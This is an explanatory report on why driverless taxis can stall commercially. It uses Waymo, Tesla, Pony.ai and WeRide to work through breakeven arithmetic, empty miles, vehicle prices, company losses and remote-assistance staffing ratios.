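# Why technically capable AI systems can stall on unit economics and edge-case costs

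## What does it mean for a capable AI system to stall?

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after somebody has shown that it works, can take decades. Cost can slow the diffusion of an artificial intelligence (AI) system even when it does its job well. Each job may be too expensive after counting the hardware, the people who step in when the system gets stuck, the insurance and the occasional expensive failure. Robotaxis, cars that sell rides with nobody in the driver's seat, have the longest public record of this problem. Google put a passenger alone in a self-driving car on a public road in 2015. Eleven years later, Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, has about 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026).

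### Four claims that sound alike

Saying that self-driving cars "work" could mean several things. The least demanding is that the system has done the job at least once in a demonstration, under conditions the builder chose. Service without a human driver on board is harder, because strangers pick the time and route, and the operator has to handle whatever happens. Profit per unit means that a ride, or a car over its working day, earns more than it costs. Wide use means that the system does a large share of the work people would otherwise do.

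Any of these can be true while the more ambitious ones are false. A company can run a driverless service for years and lose money on every trip. A car can cover its costs in one dense district while remaining rare elsewhere. Profit can also mean profit per vehicle or profit for the whole company. 虎嗅网's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the Chinese company Pony.ai has reached breakeven per vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but robotaxi companies there still lose money overall because the per-vehicle figure excludes research, computing and expansion.

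### From one ride in Austin to fifteen cities

Google began its self-driving project in 2009. According to Waymo's company history, the original goal was to drive ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes in a Toyota Prius. Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in one of the project's cars in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, and again in 2014 in a closed parking lot. In October 2015 he rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas. The engineer who invited him wrote in Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) that the car handled four-way stops, a school bus and left turns across oncoming traffic. After six years of work, the engineer felt confident that it could manage "even the most challenging situations".

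That was a strong claim to rest on one ride on a sunny Tuesday morning. The car had a top speed of 25 miles per hour, and over the following months the rest of the fleet drove another million miles with test drivers still aboard. The ride showed that such a trip was possible. A paid service also depends on how often the same car would fail over a million such trips, which one ride could not show.

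In 2017 Waymo started carrying selected riders around Phoenix, Arizona, and that November it announced that its fully self-driving vehicles "are here" (Waymo, 2017). Yet in 2020 only 5 to 10 percent of its rides had no employee in the car, and the passengers on those rides had signed non-disclosure agreements. On 8 October 2020, almost exactly five years after Mahan's ride, the company opened the driverless service to the Phoenix public (Waymo, 2020).

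San Francisco came later still. A company there needed permits from both the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Until August 2023, Waymo could charge for rides with a safety driver in the car, but driverless rides had to be free. CPUC (2023) lifted that restriction on 10 August 2023, about eight months after Waymo applied. Waymo then admitted riders from a waiting list until June 2024. Waymo (2024) reported that the list had reached nearly 300,000 sign-ups. San Francisco was only the second US city where anyone could hail one of these cars, according to Axios' *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco* (2024).

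Expansion then sped up. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* counted six US metropolitan areas in service by February 2026. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities at the start of September, and by October the total was 15. The steps within each city also got shorter. San Francisco took ten months to go from the first permitted driverless fares to rides for anyone. San Diego and Tampa took about six weeks to go from a gradual public opening to rides for anyone, a step dated in Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

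### The operators, and where things stand

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its cars combine cameras with other sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla's cars use only cameras. Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025, and in September 2026 it started taking paying riders there in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox, an Amazon company, builds its own vehicle and operates under a special exemption from the US road-safety regulator.

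The main Chinese operators are Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu has taken its Apollo Go service to London with Uber. Baidu also shut down its whole service in Wuhan for four months after a system failure, according to 虎嗅网's *方向盘消失之后* (2026). WeRide has a substantial business in the Middle East.

In December 2026, driverless taxis are an ordinary commercial service in parts of some cities and absent from most others. Waymo sells more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 US cities (新浪网, *自动驾驶，还没有赢家*, 2026), and Tesla covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 刘's report on the company's shareholder meeting, *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). Some Chinese fleets cover their costs on each car, but the companies behind them are still losing money.

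### The vocabulary of cost

Unit economics is the revenue and cost of one unit of whatever a business sells, which might be a ride, a mile, a day of one vehicle's work, or a task completed by an AI agent in an office. It leaves out company-wide spending such as research.

Within it, a fixed cost stays the same however much work the unit does. A robotaxi loses value as it ages and occupies a parking space whether or not anybody rides in it. A variable cost grows with the work: electricity, tyres, cleaning, help from staff. Write F for one car's fixed cost per day, p for the average fare and v for the variable cost of a trip. The car breaks even when the number of paid trips in a day reaches

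F ÷ (p − v).

In an invented example, a car costs $120 a day to own, the average fare is $16, and each trip costs $6 in electricity, wear, cleaning and staff time. Each trip leaves $10 towards the fixed cost, so the car needs 12 trips a day to break even. At 8 trips it loses $40 a day, and at 20 it makes $80. This is why operators care so much about utilisation, meaning the share of time a vehicle spends earning money or the number of paid trips it makes a day. If the cost per trip equals the fare, no number of trips will cover the fixed cost, and if it exceeds the fare, each extra trip adds to the loss.

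Empty miles, the miles a car drives without a paying passenger, also raise the cost of each paid mile. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used data that operators file with the CPUC to find that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in the state had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1 percent in the second. A car therefore had to drive 1.92 miles for each paid mile, up from 1.70. This raised the driving cost behind each paid mile by about 13 percent, even if the cost per mile driven did not change. Some of the empty driving may be an investment, since Waymo was preparing to enter new areas, but Hubbard notes that the cause cannot be determined from the data.

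### The vocabulary of the road

An edge case is a rare situation that the system's builders did not prepare it to handle well. In the account of the Austin ride, Waymo's engineer gave a couple on unicycles and a car coming the wrong way down a narrow street as examples of rare situations the car was already prepared for. The same situation can be an edge case for one system and not for another, and it can stop being one when engineers prepare the system to handle it well.

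Edge cases are a problem because there are so many of them. Each is rare, but together they form a "long tail" that makes up a meaningful share of what a system encounters. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and a self-driving car meets each kind once in ten million miles. No single kind seems worth a week of an engineer's time, but the car will meet one of them about every thousand miles.

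Operators limit their exposure by choosing an operating domain, which sets the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system may work without a human driver. In California the DMV approves the domain. In December 2022 Waymo's domain covered San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County, and CPUC (2024) records that the DMV approved a larger one in January 2024. A domain can also limit hours. Before August 2023, Waymo's rival Cruise could sell rides without a safety driver only in limited areas of San Francisco and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Domains can also shrink, as when Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026.

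When a driverless car meets something it cannot resolve, a person elsewhere may help in one of two ways, which the public often confuses. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers or moves the car directly. Senator Edward Markey asked the US companies about this in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that remote staff can advise Aurora's driverless trucks but cannot drive them, and that a truck's software acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo's reply described much the same arrangement. The car sends a request, an agent responds within seconds, the software uses or discards the advice, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for another car. Waymo also has a tool that staff could use to prompt a stopped car to creep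 off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but at the time of its reply it had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla, by contrast, told the senator in its letter that staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort, starting only when it is stationary or nearly so, and never above 10 miles per hour. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirmed in December that employees still move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Whether staff drive the car or only advise it affects cost as well as safety, because a remote driver is tied to one car for the whole manoeuvre, while an adviser who spends a few seconds on each question can serve many. The number of vehicles that one person on duty supports is called the supervision ratio.

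### Three ways to stall

"Stall" can mean a long gap between demonstration and service. Waymo, for example, took five years to get from its demonstration in Austin to its service in Phoenix. A more prominent example is Elon Musk's missed promise of a million robotaxis on the road by 2020. Cost may explain little of such a gap. In 2020 most of Waymo's passengers still rode with an employee in the car, which suggests that the company did not yet trust the software alone, and in San Francisco permits took up part of the time. The gap is still expensive, because a company that keeps a safety driver aboard pays for both the automated system and the driver it is meant to replace.

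Stalling can also mean a plateau, where a working service stops growing. Waymo's rides in California fell 3 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, but this looks more like an interruption than a plateau. The dip overlapped with the freeway pause, and September was the busiest month on record, 50 percent above the previous September. However, Hubbard also puts September's weekly rate only about 8 percent above the previous peak in April. A real plateau could come from high prices, too few cars, regulatory limits or weak demand.

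A stall is harder to see from outside when the service keeps growing without ever turning a profit. 虎嗅网's *Robotaxi，光会"开车"还不够* (2026) reported that WeRide was close to breaking even in the Middle East, yet the company lost 401 million yuan in the second quarter of 2026. That loss could come from research spending that a larger fleet of profitable cars would eventually cover, or from cars that each lose money, in which case a larger fleet would lose more. Investors can fund either kind of company's growth for years. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, but a company might want that much money to expand quickly whether or not its cars were profitable.

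Only this last kind of stall is by definition a problem of unit economics. Attributing the other two to cost requires evidence, because a cheaper car would not help a company whose software is not ready or whose permit covers only one county.

### Why robotaxis are a good test, and an odd one

Robotaxis have operated long enough to compare what people expected with what happened. Much of the record is public because operators in California must report their rides and miles to the regulator, and several of the companies publish accounts for shareholders. Robotaxi fares can also be compared with the price of a human driver, a clearer comparison than most other jobs AI has started to do allow. Waymo charges a base fee plus time and distance, much as Uber and Lyft do, so anyone can compare prices for the same journey.

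Robotaxis are an unusual case because expanding the service requires more physical equipment and mistakes can injure people. Software can reach a thousand more customers without a factory, though it still needs computing power. Adding a thousand robotaxis requires a thousand more cars full of sensors, places to charge and clean them, and often new permits in each new city. A manager can read an AI agent's draft before it goes out, but a car that misjudges a pedestrian can hurt them before anyone reviews its decision.

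## What does a driverless ride cost, and when is it cheaper than one with a human driver?

A driverless ride costs less than one with a human driver when the car makes enough paid trips a day to cover the cost of owning it. The number of trips needed depends mainly on the price of the car and local fares. Pony.ai reports that its cars cover their own costs in two Chinese cities at about 23 trips a day. Waymo's cars make about 20 and earn far more per trip, but they also cost several times as much, and Alphabet does not report whether each car covers its costs.

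### Building up the cost of a trip

The breakeven formula F ÷ (p − v) treats a car's fixed cost per day, F, as a single number. Splitting F in two separates the price of the car from everything else. Let C be the price of a car complete with sensors and computers, L the number of days it stays in service, and D the car's other fixed costs per day. With n paid trips a day and a variable cost of v per trip,

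cost per trip = (C ÷ L + D) ÷ n + v.

The term C ÷ L is depreciation, the part of the purchase price that each day in service uses up.

Pony.ai counts seven costs when it works out whether a car pays for itself: depreciation, charging, pay for remote and ground staff, cleaning and repair, insurance, parking, and network connections. Leo Wang, the company's chief financial officer, told investors in November 2026 that depreciation makes up about half of the total, according to 每日经济新闻's *Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？* (2026).

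Parking and network connections belong in D, and so does insurance when the operator pays a yearly premium for each car. Charging belongs in v. Cleaning and repair belong partly in each, since a car needs a wash even after a slow day but its tyres wear with distance. Staff costs are the hardest to place because the company has to roster people for the whole service day, but the number it needs depends on how often the cars get stuck.

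The earlier invented example, a car that costs $120 a day to own and $6 a trip to run, fits this formula. Suppose the car costs $150,000 and lasts five years, or 1,825 days. Depreciation is then $82 a day, which leaves $38 a day for the other fixed costs. At 20 trips a day, each trip carries $4.11 of depreciation. A $60,000 car would carry $1.64, and the $150,000 car at 30 trips a day would carry $2.74. Adding the other costs gives these illustrative totals per trip:

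| Price of the car | 10 trips a day | 20 trips a day | 30 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $18.02 | $12.01 | $10.01 |
| $60,000 | $13.09 | $9.54 | $8.36 |

The cheaper car saves nearly $5 a trip when business is slow but only $1.65 when it is busy. Each trip still adds $6 in costs, regardless of the car's price or how many trips it makes.

The five-year life is a guess, as operators' own figures have to be. Wang said on Pony.ai's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that the company assumes six years for its seventh-generation robotaxi, the model it now deploys. But a car that makes 30 trips a day covers 50% more miles than one that makes 20. If distance wears it out before age does, it lasts three years and four months instead of five years, and depreciation stays at $4.11 a trip however busy the car is. *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost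 Robotaxis* (2026) gives the design life of the company's new driverless light truck as 600,000 kilometres or 20,000 operating hours, so Pony.ai evidently measures wear by use for at least one vehicle. High utilisation therefore saves less than the table suggests, though it still spreads parking, insurance and the rest of D over more riders.

### What the driver's share has to pay for

If the ride-hailing platform passes 70 percent of the example's $16 fare to the driver, the driver receives $11.20. Depreciation on the driverless car is $4.11 a ride, so counting only depreciation, the car seems to save about $7 a ride.

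That comparison leaves out most of the driverless car's costs. The driver's $11.20 also covers a car, fuel, insurance and cleaning, and someone there to help when a road is closed or a passenger leaves a door open. It should be compared with the full cost of a driverless trip. At 20 trips a day, a driverless trip costs $12.01 in a $150,000 car, slightly more than the human driver, and $9.54 in a $60,000 car, which is less. The remaining 30 percent of the fare gives the robotaxi company no advantage, because it also has to pay for an app, payment processing and customer support, or give a platform a share of the fare for providing them.

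Replacing the fare with the driver's share in the breakeven formula gives the number of daily trips at which a driverless ride costs the same as one with a human driver. With these invented figures, the $150,000 car needs 24 trips a day and the $60,000 car needs 14. These numbers depend heavily on what drivers earn. If the driver's share were 80 percent of the fare, the expensive car would need only 18 trips. At 60 percent it would need 34, which is more than most robotaxis complete on an average day. Robotaxis save the most where drivers are expensive, so the same car could be cheaper than a human driver in San Francisco but not in a city with low wages.

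In an early academic estimate published in 2020, Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez modelled robotaxis in San Francisco and concluded that riding in one would cost more per mile than owning an older car. This was partly because the robotaxis would spend much of the day without a passenger and partly because people would still have to monitor them. A private car is harder to beat on cost than a taxi because people who drive themselves don't charge for their time, so a robotaxi could be cheaper than a taxi and still cost more than driving an older car.

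### Empty miles and quiet hours

A human driver also covers miles without a passenger, on the way to a pickup or back from the airport. The driver bears most of that cost, because platforms generally pay for the trip. When the operator owns the car, it pays for the empty miles itself. At the 1.92 miles per paid mile that Hubbard found in California, Waymo paid for electricity and wear on 9.6 miles to sell a five-mile ride. The operator also loses revenue when the car is empty, because the car could have spent that time on another fare.

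Estimates of cost per mile are hard to use when it is unclear whether they cover every mile the car drives or only paid miles. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), by a forecaster who worked at Waymo in 2019 and 2020, cites Morgan Stanley analysts' estimates of about $1.40 a mile for Waymo and $0.81 for Tesla. If the $1.40 covers every mile, a five-mile ride in California costs Waymo about $13.40. If it covers only paid miles, the ride costs $7. Tesla's lower figure also describes a much smaller operation. FutureSearch counted 25 Teslas running without supervision, compared with thousands of Waymo cars.

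Quiet hours are also expensive for a company that owns its fleet. If riders in a city want 1,000 cars at six in the evening and 200 at four in the morning, a platform with human drivers can rely on them to come out for the rush, go home afterwards, and use the same cars for their own errands. An operator that buys 1,000 robotaxis to meet the evening peak has 800 sitting idle at four in the morning, and they lose value in the depot at the same rate as on the road. The last cars it buys might make only four trips a day. In the invented example, each of those trips would cost $36 with the $150,000 car and almost $24 with the $60,000 one, against a fare of $16.

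An operator does better to buy only as many cars as it can keep busy and leave peak demand to others. Robotaxis have an advantage in serving steady demand because they don't depend on drivers' shifts and can charge whenever business is slow. A platform with both robotaxis and human drivers could use robotaxis for steady demand and add human drivers at rush hour. Pony.ai and WeRide already work with Uber abroad, although both describe those deals mainly as a way to find riders and partners who will pay for the cars.

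### What the cars cost

FutureSearch estimates that the Jaguar I-PACE, which makes up most of Waymo's older fleet, costs $150,000 to $200,000 with all its equipment. Spread over five years at 20 trips a day, that is $4.11 to $5.48 a trip. Twenty trips a day looks about right, because 500,000 rides a week across 4,000 cars is about 18 a day per car, and some of those cars are probably not in service.

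Zeekr, a subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds Waymo's next car, the Ojai, in Ningbo. The Ojai has 42 percent fewer sensors than the Jaguar, which saves money, though the effect on safety is a separate question. Press reports put its price at around $32,000, but that covers only the base vehicle. Zeekr ships it without connected-car hardware, and Waymo adds the sensors and computers at a plant in Mesa, Arizona.

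FutureSearch's claim that an Ojai could pay for itself in three or four months relies on the $32,000, which excludes the sensors a robotaxi needs, and on a published rule of thumb that a $125,000 robotaxi making 30 trips a day earns back its price in a year. That rule implies about $11.40 of profit per trip before the cost of the car, so a $32,000 car making 30 trips a day would pay for itself in about 93 days. But Waymo's cars make 20 trips a day, and FutureSearch itself reports an effective import duty of close to 127 percent on the vehicles. If that duty applies to the $32,000, the car costs about $73,000 before sensors and would take more than ten months to pay for itself at 20 trips a day, which would still be quick for a vehicle that lasts five years.

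The other new vehicle is a version of the Hyundai Ioniq 5, built in Georgia. FutureSearch expects shipments to begin in the last quarter of 2026, under an order for 50,000 cars over several years, but gives no price. Waymo may come to depend on the Ioniq 5 because FutureSearch estimates a 33 percent chance of a federal restriction on imports of the Ojai, the cheaper car, before the end of June 2027. A ban would remove the Ojai just as Waymo had built its expansion around it.

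Pony.ai's vehicles are much cheaper. The company says the parts in its self-driving equipment cost 70 percent less in its current model than in the previous one, and it expects its 2027 robotaxi for the Chinese market to cost less than 230,000 yuan, or about $34,000, including that equipment. If so, Pony.ai will pay about as much for a finished robotaxi as Waymo reportedly pays for the Ojai's base vehicle before duties.

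### Breaking even in Guangzhou and Shenzhen

Pony.ai announced in *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025) that its newest cars had reached breakeven across Guangzhou. Wang said on the earnings call that revenue was 299 yuan per car per day after discounts and refunds, on 23 orders, which works out to 13 yuan (about two dollars) a ride. He listed the costs but gave no amounts, so investors can't verify the breakeven claim from these figures.

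The evidence was thin at first because the figures were a two-week average from soon after the new cars entered service. Registrations had nearly doubled within a week of the launch, so some riders were probably trying the service out. The second announcement, *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*, covered all of February 2026, when each car averaged 338 yuan a day on 23 orders. That month included the Chinese New Year holiday, when the Shenzhen cars averaged 26 paid orders a day. But the result seems to have lasted. Pony.ai's revenue and orders per car in Shenzhen reached record highs in March, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Wang said again in November that cars in both cities were profitable. All of this comes from the company, which chooses what to count, but a year of consistent claims to shareholders is stronger evidence than a two-week average.

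The two disclosures allow a rough check. At breakeven, a Guangzhou car cost about 299 yuan a day to run, equal to its revenue. If depreciation was half of that, as Wang said a year later, it came to about 150 yuan a day, which over six years implies a price of roughly 330,000 yuan per car. Depreciation on the 2027 model, at 230,000 yuan, would be 105 yuan a day. The saving of 45 yuan equals the revenue from three to four rides, so a Guangzhou car that now breaks even at 23 orders a day would need 20 or fewer.

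The number of rides each car gives a day matters even more. Pony.ai's Chinese fleet averaged 15 rides per car a day from early 2025 until the company listed in Hong Kong that November. At 13 yuan a ride, that brings in 195 yuan a day, about 100 yuan less than a Guangzhou car's daily cost. The older cars in the fleet cost more to build, which would widen the gap.

A denser fleet explains much of the improvement. Pony.ai said that riders in late 2025 waited about half as long as a year earlier, and a car that starts closer to its next passenger drives fewer empty miles and fits in more trips. Tiancheng Lou, its chief technology officer, told analysts on the same call that the company could not expand its service area much faster than its fleet, because spreading the same cars over more streets would lower the density. Breaking even in Guangzhou therefore does not guarantee the same result in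 the next city, where the service starts with few cars, long waits and low utilisation, and the operator pays for that period before the figures improve.

WeRide reported the same milestone a year after Pony.ai. Its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) announced that its Guangzhou operation had reached positive unit economics per vehicle, and that its cars in China averaged 21 orders a day, with a peak of 33. 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026) pointed out that WeRide gave no figure for the profit or loss on a car. The milestone also covers only a small part of WeRide's robotaxi business, since more than 90 percent of its third-quarter robotaxi revenue of just over 100 million yuan came from abroad.

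Abroad, WeRide and Pony.ai increasingly sell their cars to partners. WeRide then takes a share of the revenue per mile for about six years, an arrangement that its chief financial officer, Jennifer Li, says is profitable for both sides. Pony.ai charges a licence fee for the software. The partner takes on the depreciation, but fares still have to cover it. 虎嗅网 points out that a partner who cannot fill the cars will not buy more of them. Selling cars can also raise revenue before ridership grows. Pony.ai's product revenue, which comes largely from delivering robotaxis to partners, grew by 124.5 percent in the first nine months of 2026, against 66 percent for services.

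Relative to fares, Waymo's car is cheaper than Pony.ai's. FutureSearch estimates Waymo's ride revenue at roughly $130 million a quarter, which at half a million rides a week is about $20 a ride. A $150,000 to $200,000 Jaguar therefore costs as much as 7,500 to 10,000 rides bring in. Pony.ai's car, at the 330,000 yuan worked out above, costs as much as 25,000 Guangzhou rides bring in. If Waymo still loses money on a typical ride, the $5 of depreciation is unlikely to be the main reason, and the explanation would have to be American wages, depots, insurance and empty miles. A cheaper vehicle would save Waymo a smaller share of its fare than it would save Pony.ai.

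### Why profitable cars can belong to a loss-making company

Alphabet reports Waymo inside a group of businesses called Other Bets. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the group took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Adding the losses FutureSearch lists for the first two quarters brings the nine-month loss to almost $6 billion.

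Alphabet's Other Bets segment combines several businesses, including internet services as well as Waymo, and outsiders can't tell how much of its loss comes from the cars. If all of it did, Waymo would be losing about $315 on each of its 6.5 million or so rides in the quarter. Depreciation on the car is only $5 a ride, so most of the loss must come from research, computing, expansion into new cities, staff pay and the other businesses in the group. Other Bets losses also include charges that have little to do with operations, such as the $2.1 billion for share-based pay in the last quarter of 2025, which FutureSearch ties to the rise in Waymo's valuation. The Other Bets figures are therefore weak evidence of what a ride costs, though they are good evidence that Alphabet is spending heavily.

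The Chinese company WeRide earned a gross profit of 138 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and spent 465 million on research, 1.45 times its revenue. Its net loss of 310 million yuan was almost the same as a year earlier, but only because departing employees forfeited share awards that the company had already recorded as an expense. Without share-based pay, the loss grew by 22 percent. Li expects at least one quarter of positive cash flow in 2028 and breakeven for the whole of 2029.

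Pony.ai's filing for the same quarter, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reports revenue of $44.6 million and gross profit of $7.9 million. Operating expenses were $76.6 million, including $60.1 million for research. The net loss of $136.3 million mostly reflects a fall in the value of financial assets the company holds, so the operating loss of $68.7 million is a better guide to the robotaxi business. The operating loss barely changed from the year before even though revenue grew by 75 percent, which is what one would expect if research spending is roughly fixed and sales are slowly catching up.

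At its present gross margin of 17.8 percent, Pony.ai would need nearly ten times its current revenue to cover its operating expenses. Wang told 每日经济新闻 that the company needs at least 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis on the road before its free cash flow turns positive. It had 2,768 at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year.

Pony.ai's operating expenses come to about 2,000 yuan per day for each robotaxi in its current fleet, six times what a Shenzhen car took in. Some of that spending goes to trucks and other products, but even with 40,000 to 50,000 cars, each would have to earn roughly 110 to 140 yuan a day beyond its own costs to cover these expenses. That is a third or more of the 338 yuan a car collected in Shenzhen. The company has said it will keep its unit economics "at or around current levels" while it expands, which means little more than breakeven. The cheaper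 2027 car would contribute about 45 yuan a day toward the shortfall. The rest would have to come from more rides, higher fares, lower running costs or sales abroad, where Pony.ai says it is concentrating on cities with higher fares.

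## How many people does each driverless car still need?

Waymo keeps about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, which probably adds less than a dollar to the cost of a ride. That ratio leaves out the people who clean the cars, repair them and fetch them when they cannot move. On a bad day, a fleet can also need several times as many assistants as on an ordinary one.

### After a Waymo sends a request

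Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them drive. The software sends a request when a car meets something ambiguous, sometimes even when the car could confidently carry on. Waymo's system then finds a free agent the company has certified for that type of request. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a passenger has got out or left a mess. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle.

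According to Waymo's February letter to Senator Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. When an agent does give advice, the software checks it against current sensor data. In one video Waymo published, the car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. A separate group of senior staff in the United States handles collisions, dealing with the police, the passengers and the tow truck.

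Aurora's driverless trucks work in a similar way. Interiano, who wrote the company's reply to the senator, said a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. A late answer should therefore not cause a crash, but it can still be expensive because a vehicle waiting at the roadside earns nothing. The vehicle may also block traffic.

### When Tesla's staff drive the car

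Tesla's staff can nudge a stuck car forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its computer before they resort to driving it. According to the company's letter, Tesla lets them drive remotely so that a car can be moved without waiting for an employee or a first responder to reach it.

A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so its owner cannot take over when it gets stuck. Elon Musk described how Tesla handles this at its shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, while explaining why the company has been slow to sell the car to the public. 箫雨's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026) reports him saying that Tesla's own team connects to a stuck car and drives it like a radio-controlled toy, and that it would be dangerous to give everyone on the internet that ability. Tesla is writing software that would let owners free their own cars. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk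 Says* quotes Musk as expecting it "in like a week or two".

When a question and answer have failed to free a car, an operator might want to use remote driving despite the risks because it is much cheaper than sending a crew. At a rough rate of $30 an hour per person, five minutes of a remote driver's time costs $2.50, while sending two people for an hour costs $60, plus the cost of the van.

### Wrong answers, slow connections

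The fullest public account of this work is *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) 14 questions each. All seven assured the office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), however, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car's safeguard against bad advice works best when its sensors can contradict that advice, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video. It offers less protection when the software has asked for help because it could not settle the matter itself, and the car can then act on a human error.

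The senator's office also worried about latency, the delay in sending information between the car and the agent. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo reported about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses staff abroad, and it requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one.

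Latency matters much more when a remote agent is driving the car than when the agent is advising it. The research that the senator's office cites found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a threshold for remote advice. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to an exchange of advice that takes several seconds, provided the car checks the answer before acting on it. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, a remotely driven car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, and the driver's command then has to travel back to the car. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive cars remotely, gave no latency figures.

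The licence objection is stronger, because an agent asked about a school bus or an unusual road sign needs to know local law. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents on local road rules and retrains everyone every six months. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that Markey had asked the US road-safety regulator to investigate and was preparing legislation.

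### How often do the cars need help?

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need remote assistance. Their reasons included commercial secrecy. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well a car drives, because the car resolves most of them alone and requests per mile have been falling. May Mobility pointed out that companies have no common definition of a request, so comparing their figures could mislead.

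Both points have some merit. A company could lower its count of requests by making its cars less cautious, which nobody should want. But companies could avoid that problem by instead publishing the minutes of human attention per thousand miles, which is what they pay for. Motional has disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. This is evidence that engineers can remove a whole category of question, but the falling share does not show how much the total number of interactions fell.

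Waymo's letter treats its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, yet gives both of the numbers needed to work it out. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is one agent for roughly 43 cars. A week has 168 hours, so Waymo staffs 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week. Over the same week the cars drive about 4 million miles and complete 400,000 paid trips, which gives

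- 10.6 seconds of an agent's paid time per mile, and
- 1.8 minutes per trip.

At an assumed $30 an hour, including the employer's other costs, remote assistance costs about 9 cents a mile and 88 cents a trip, a little over 4 percent of Waymo's average fare of around $20. If the agents in the Philippines cost $10 an hour, the average hourly cost falls to $20 and the cost per trip to 59 cents. Both per-trip figures are much less than the $4 to $5 of depreciation on the car. Waymo has since grown to about 4,000 cars, so the ratio of agents to cars may have changed.

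Keeping 70 people on duty at all times requires a much larger staff. Tesla's remote operators typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in their seats and work at most five days in a row. At five shifts a week, filling one seat around the clock takes about four and a half people. If Waymo's agents work similar hours, 70 seats require more than 300 employees, or about one for every ten cars.

### The people outside the ratio

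In its letter, Waymo calls its remote agents "a relatively small portion" of the staff behind the service. It also lists mechanics, electricians, security guards, depot managers, the workers who get cars ready for passengers and the professional drivers who test the technology, but does not say how many there are.

Cleaning is the easiest of these jobs to overlook, because a taxi driver does it unpaid between fares. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker who had found human faeces in the back seat, and apparently worse. Tesla has had the same problem. *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) quotes Musk telling shareholders that "the taxi life is a hard life" and that Tesla will have to make the seats easy to clean.

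Even modest amounts of this work cost as much as remote assistance. If each car needs half an hour of cleaning, charging and inspection a day at the same $30 an hour, the work costs $15 a day. At 19 trips a day, the average implied by Waymo's letter, that adds 79 cents to each trip. An hour a day would add $1.58. Roadside crews add a further cost, which depends on how often a car gets into a situation that no remote agent can resolve.

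The best-known figure for all of this work together dates from November 2023, when *The New York Times* reported that Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, employed about 1.5 operations workers for every car, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The report came a month after a crash that led Cruise to take its cars off the road. The figure does not show that people secretly drive robotaxis, though it is still quoted as if it did. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, that the staffing figure seemed to include people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars, and that Cruise had deliberately overstaffed a small fleet.

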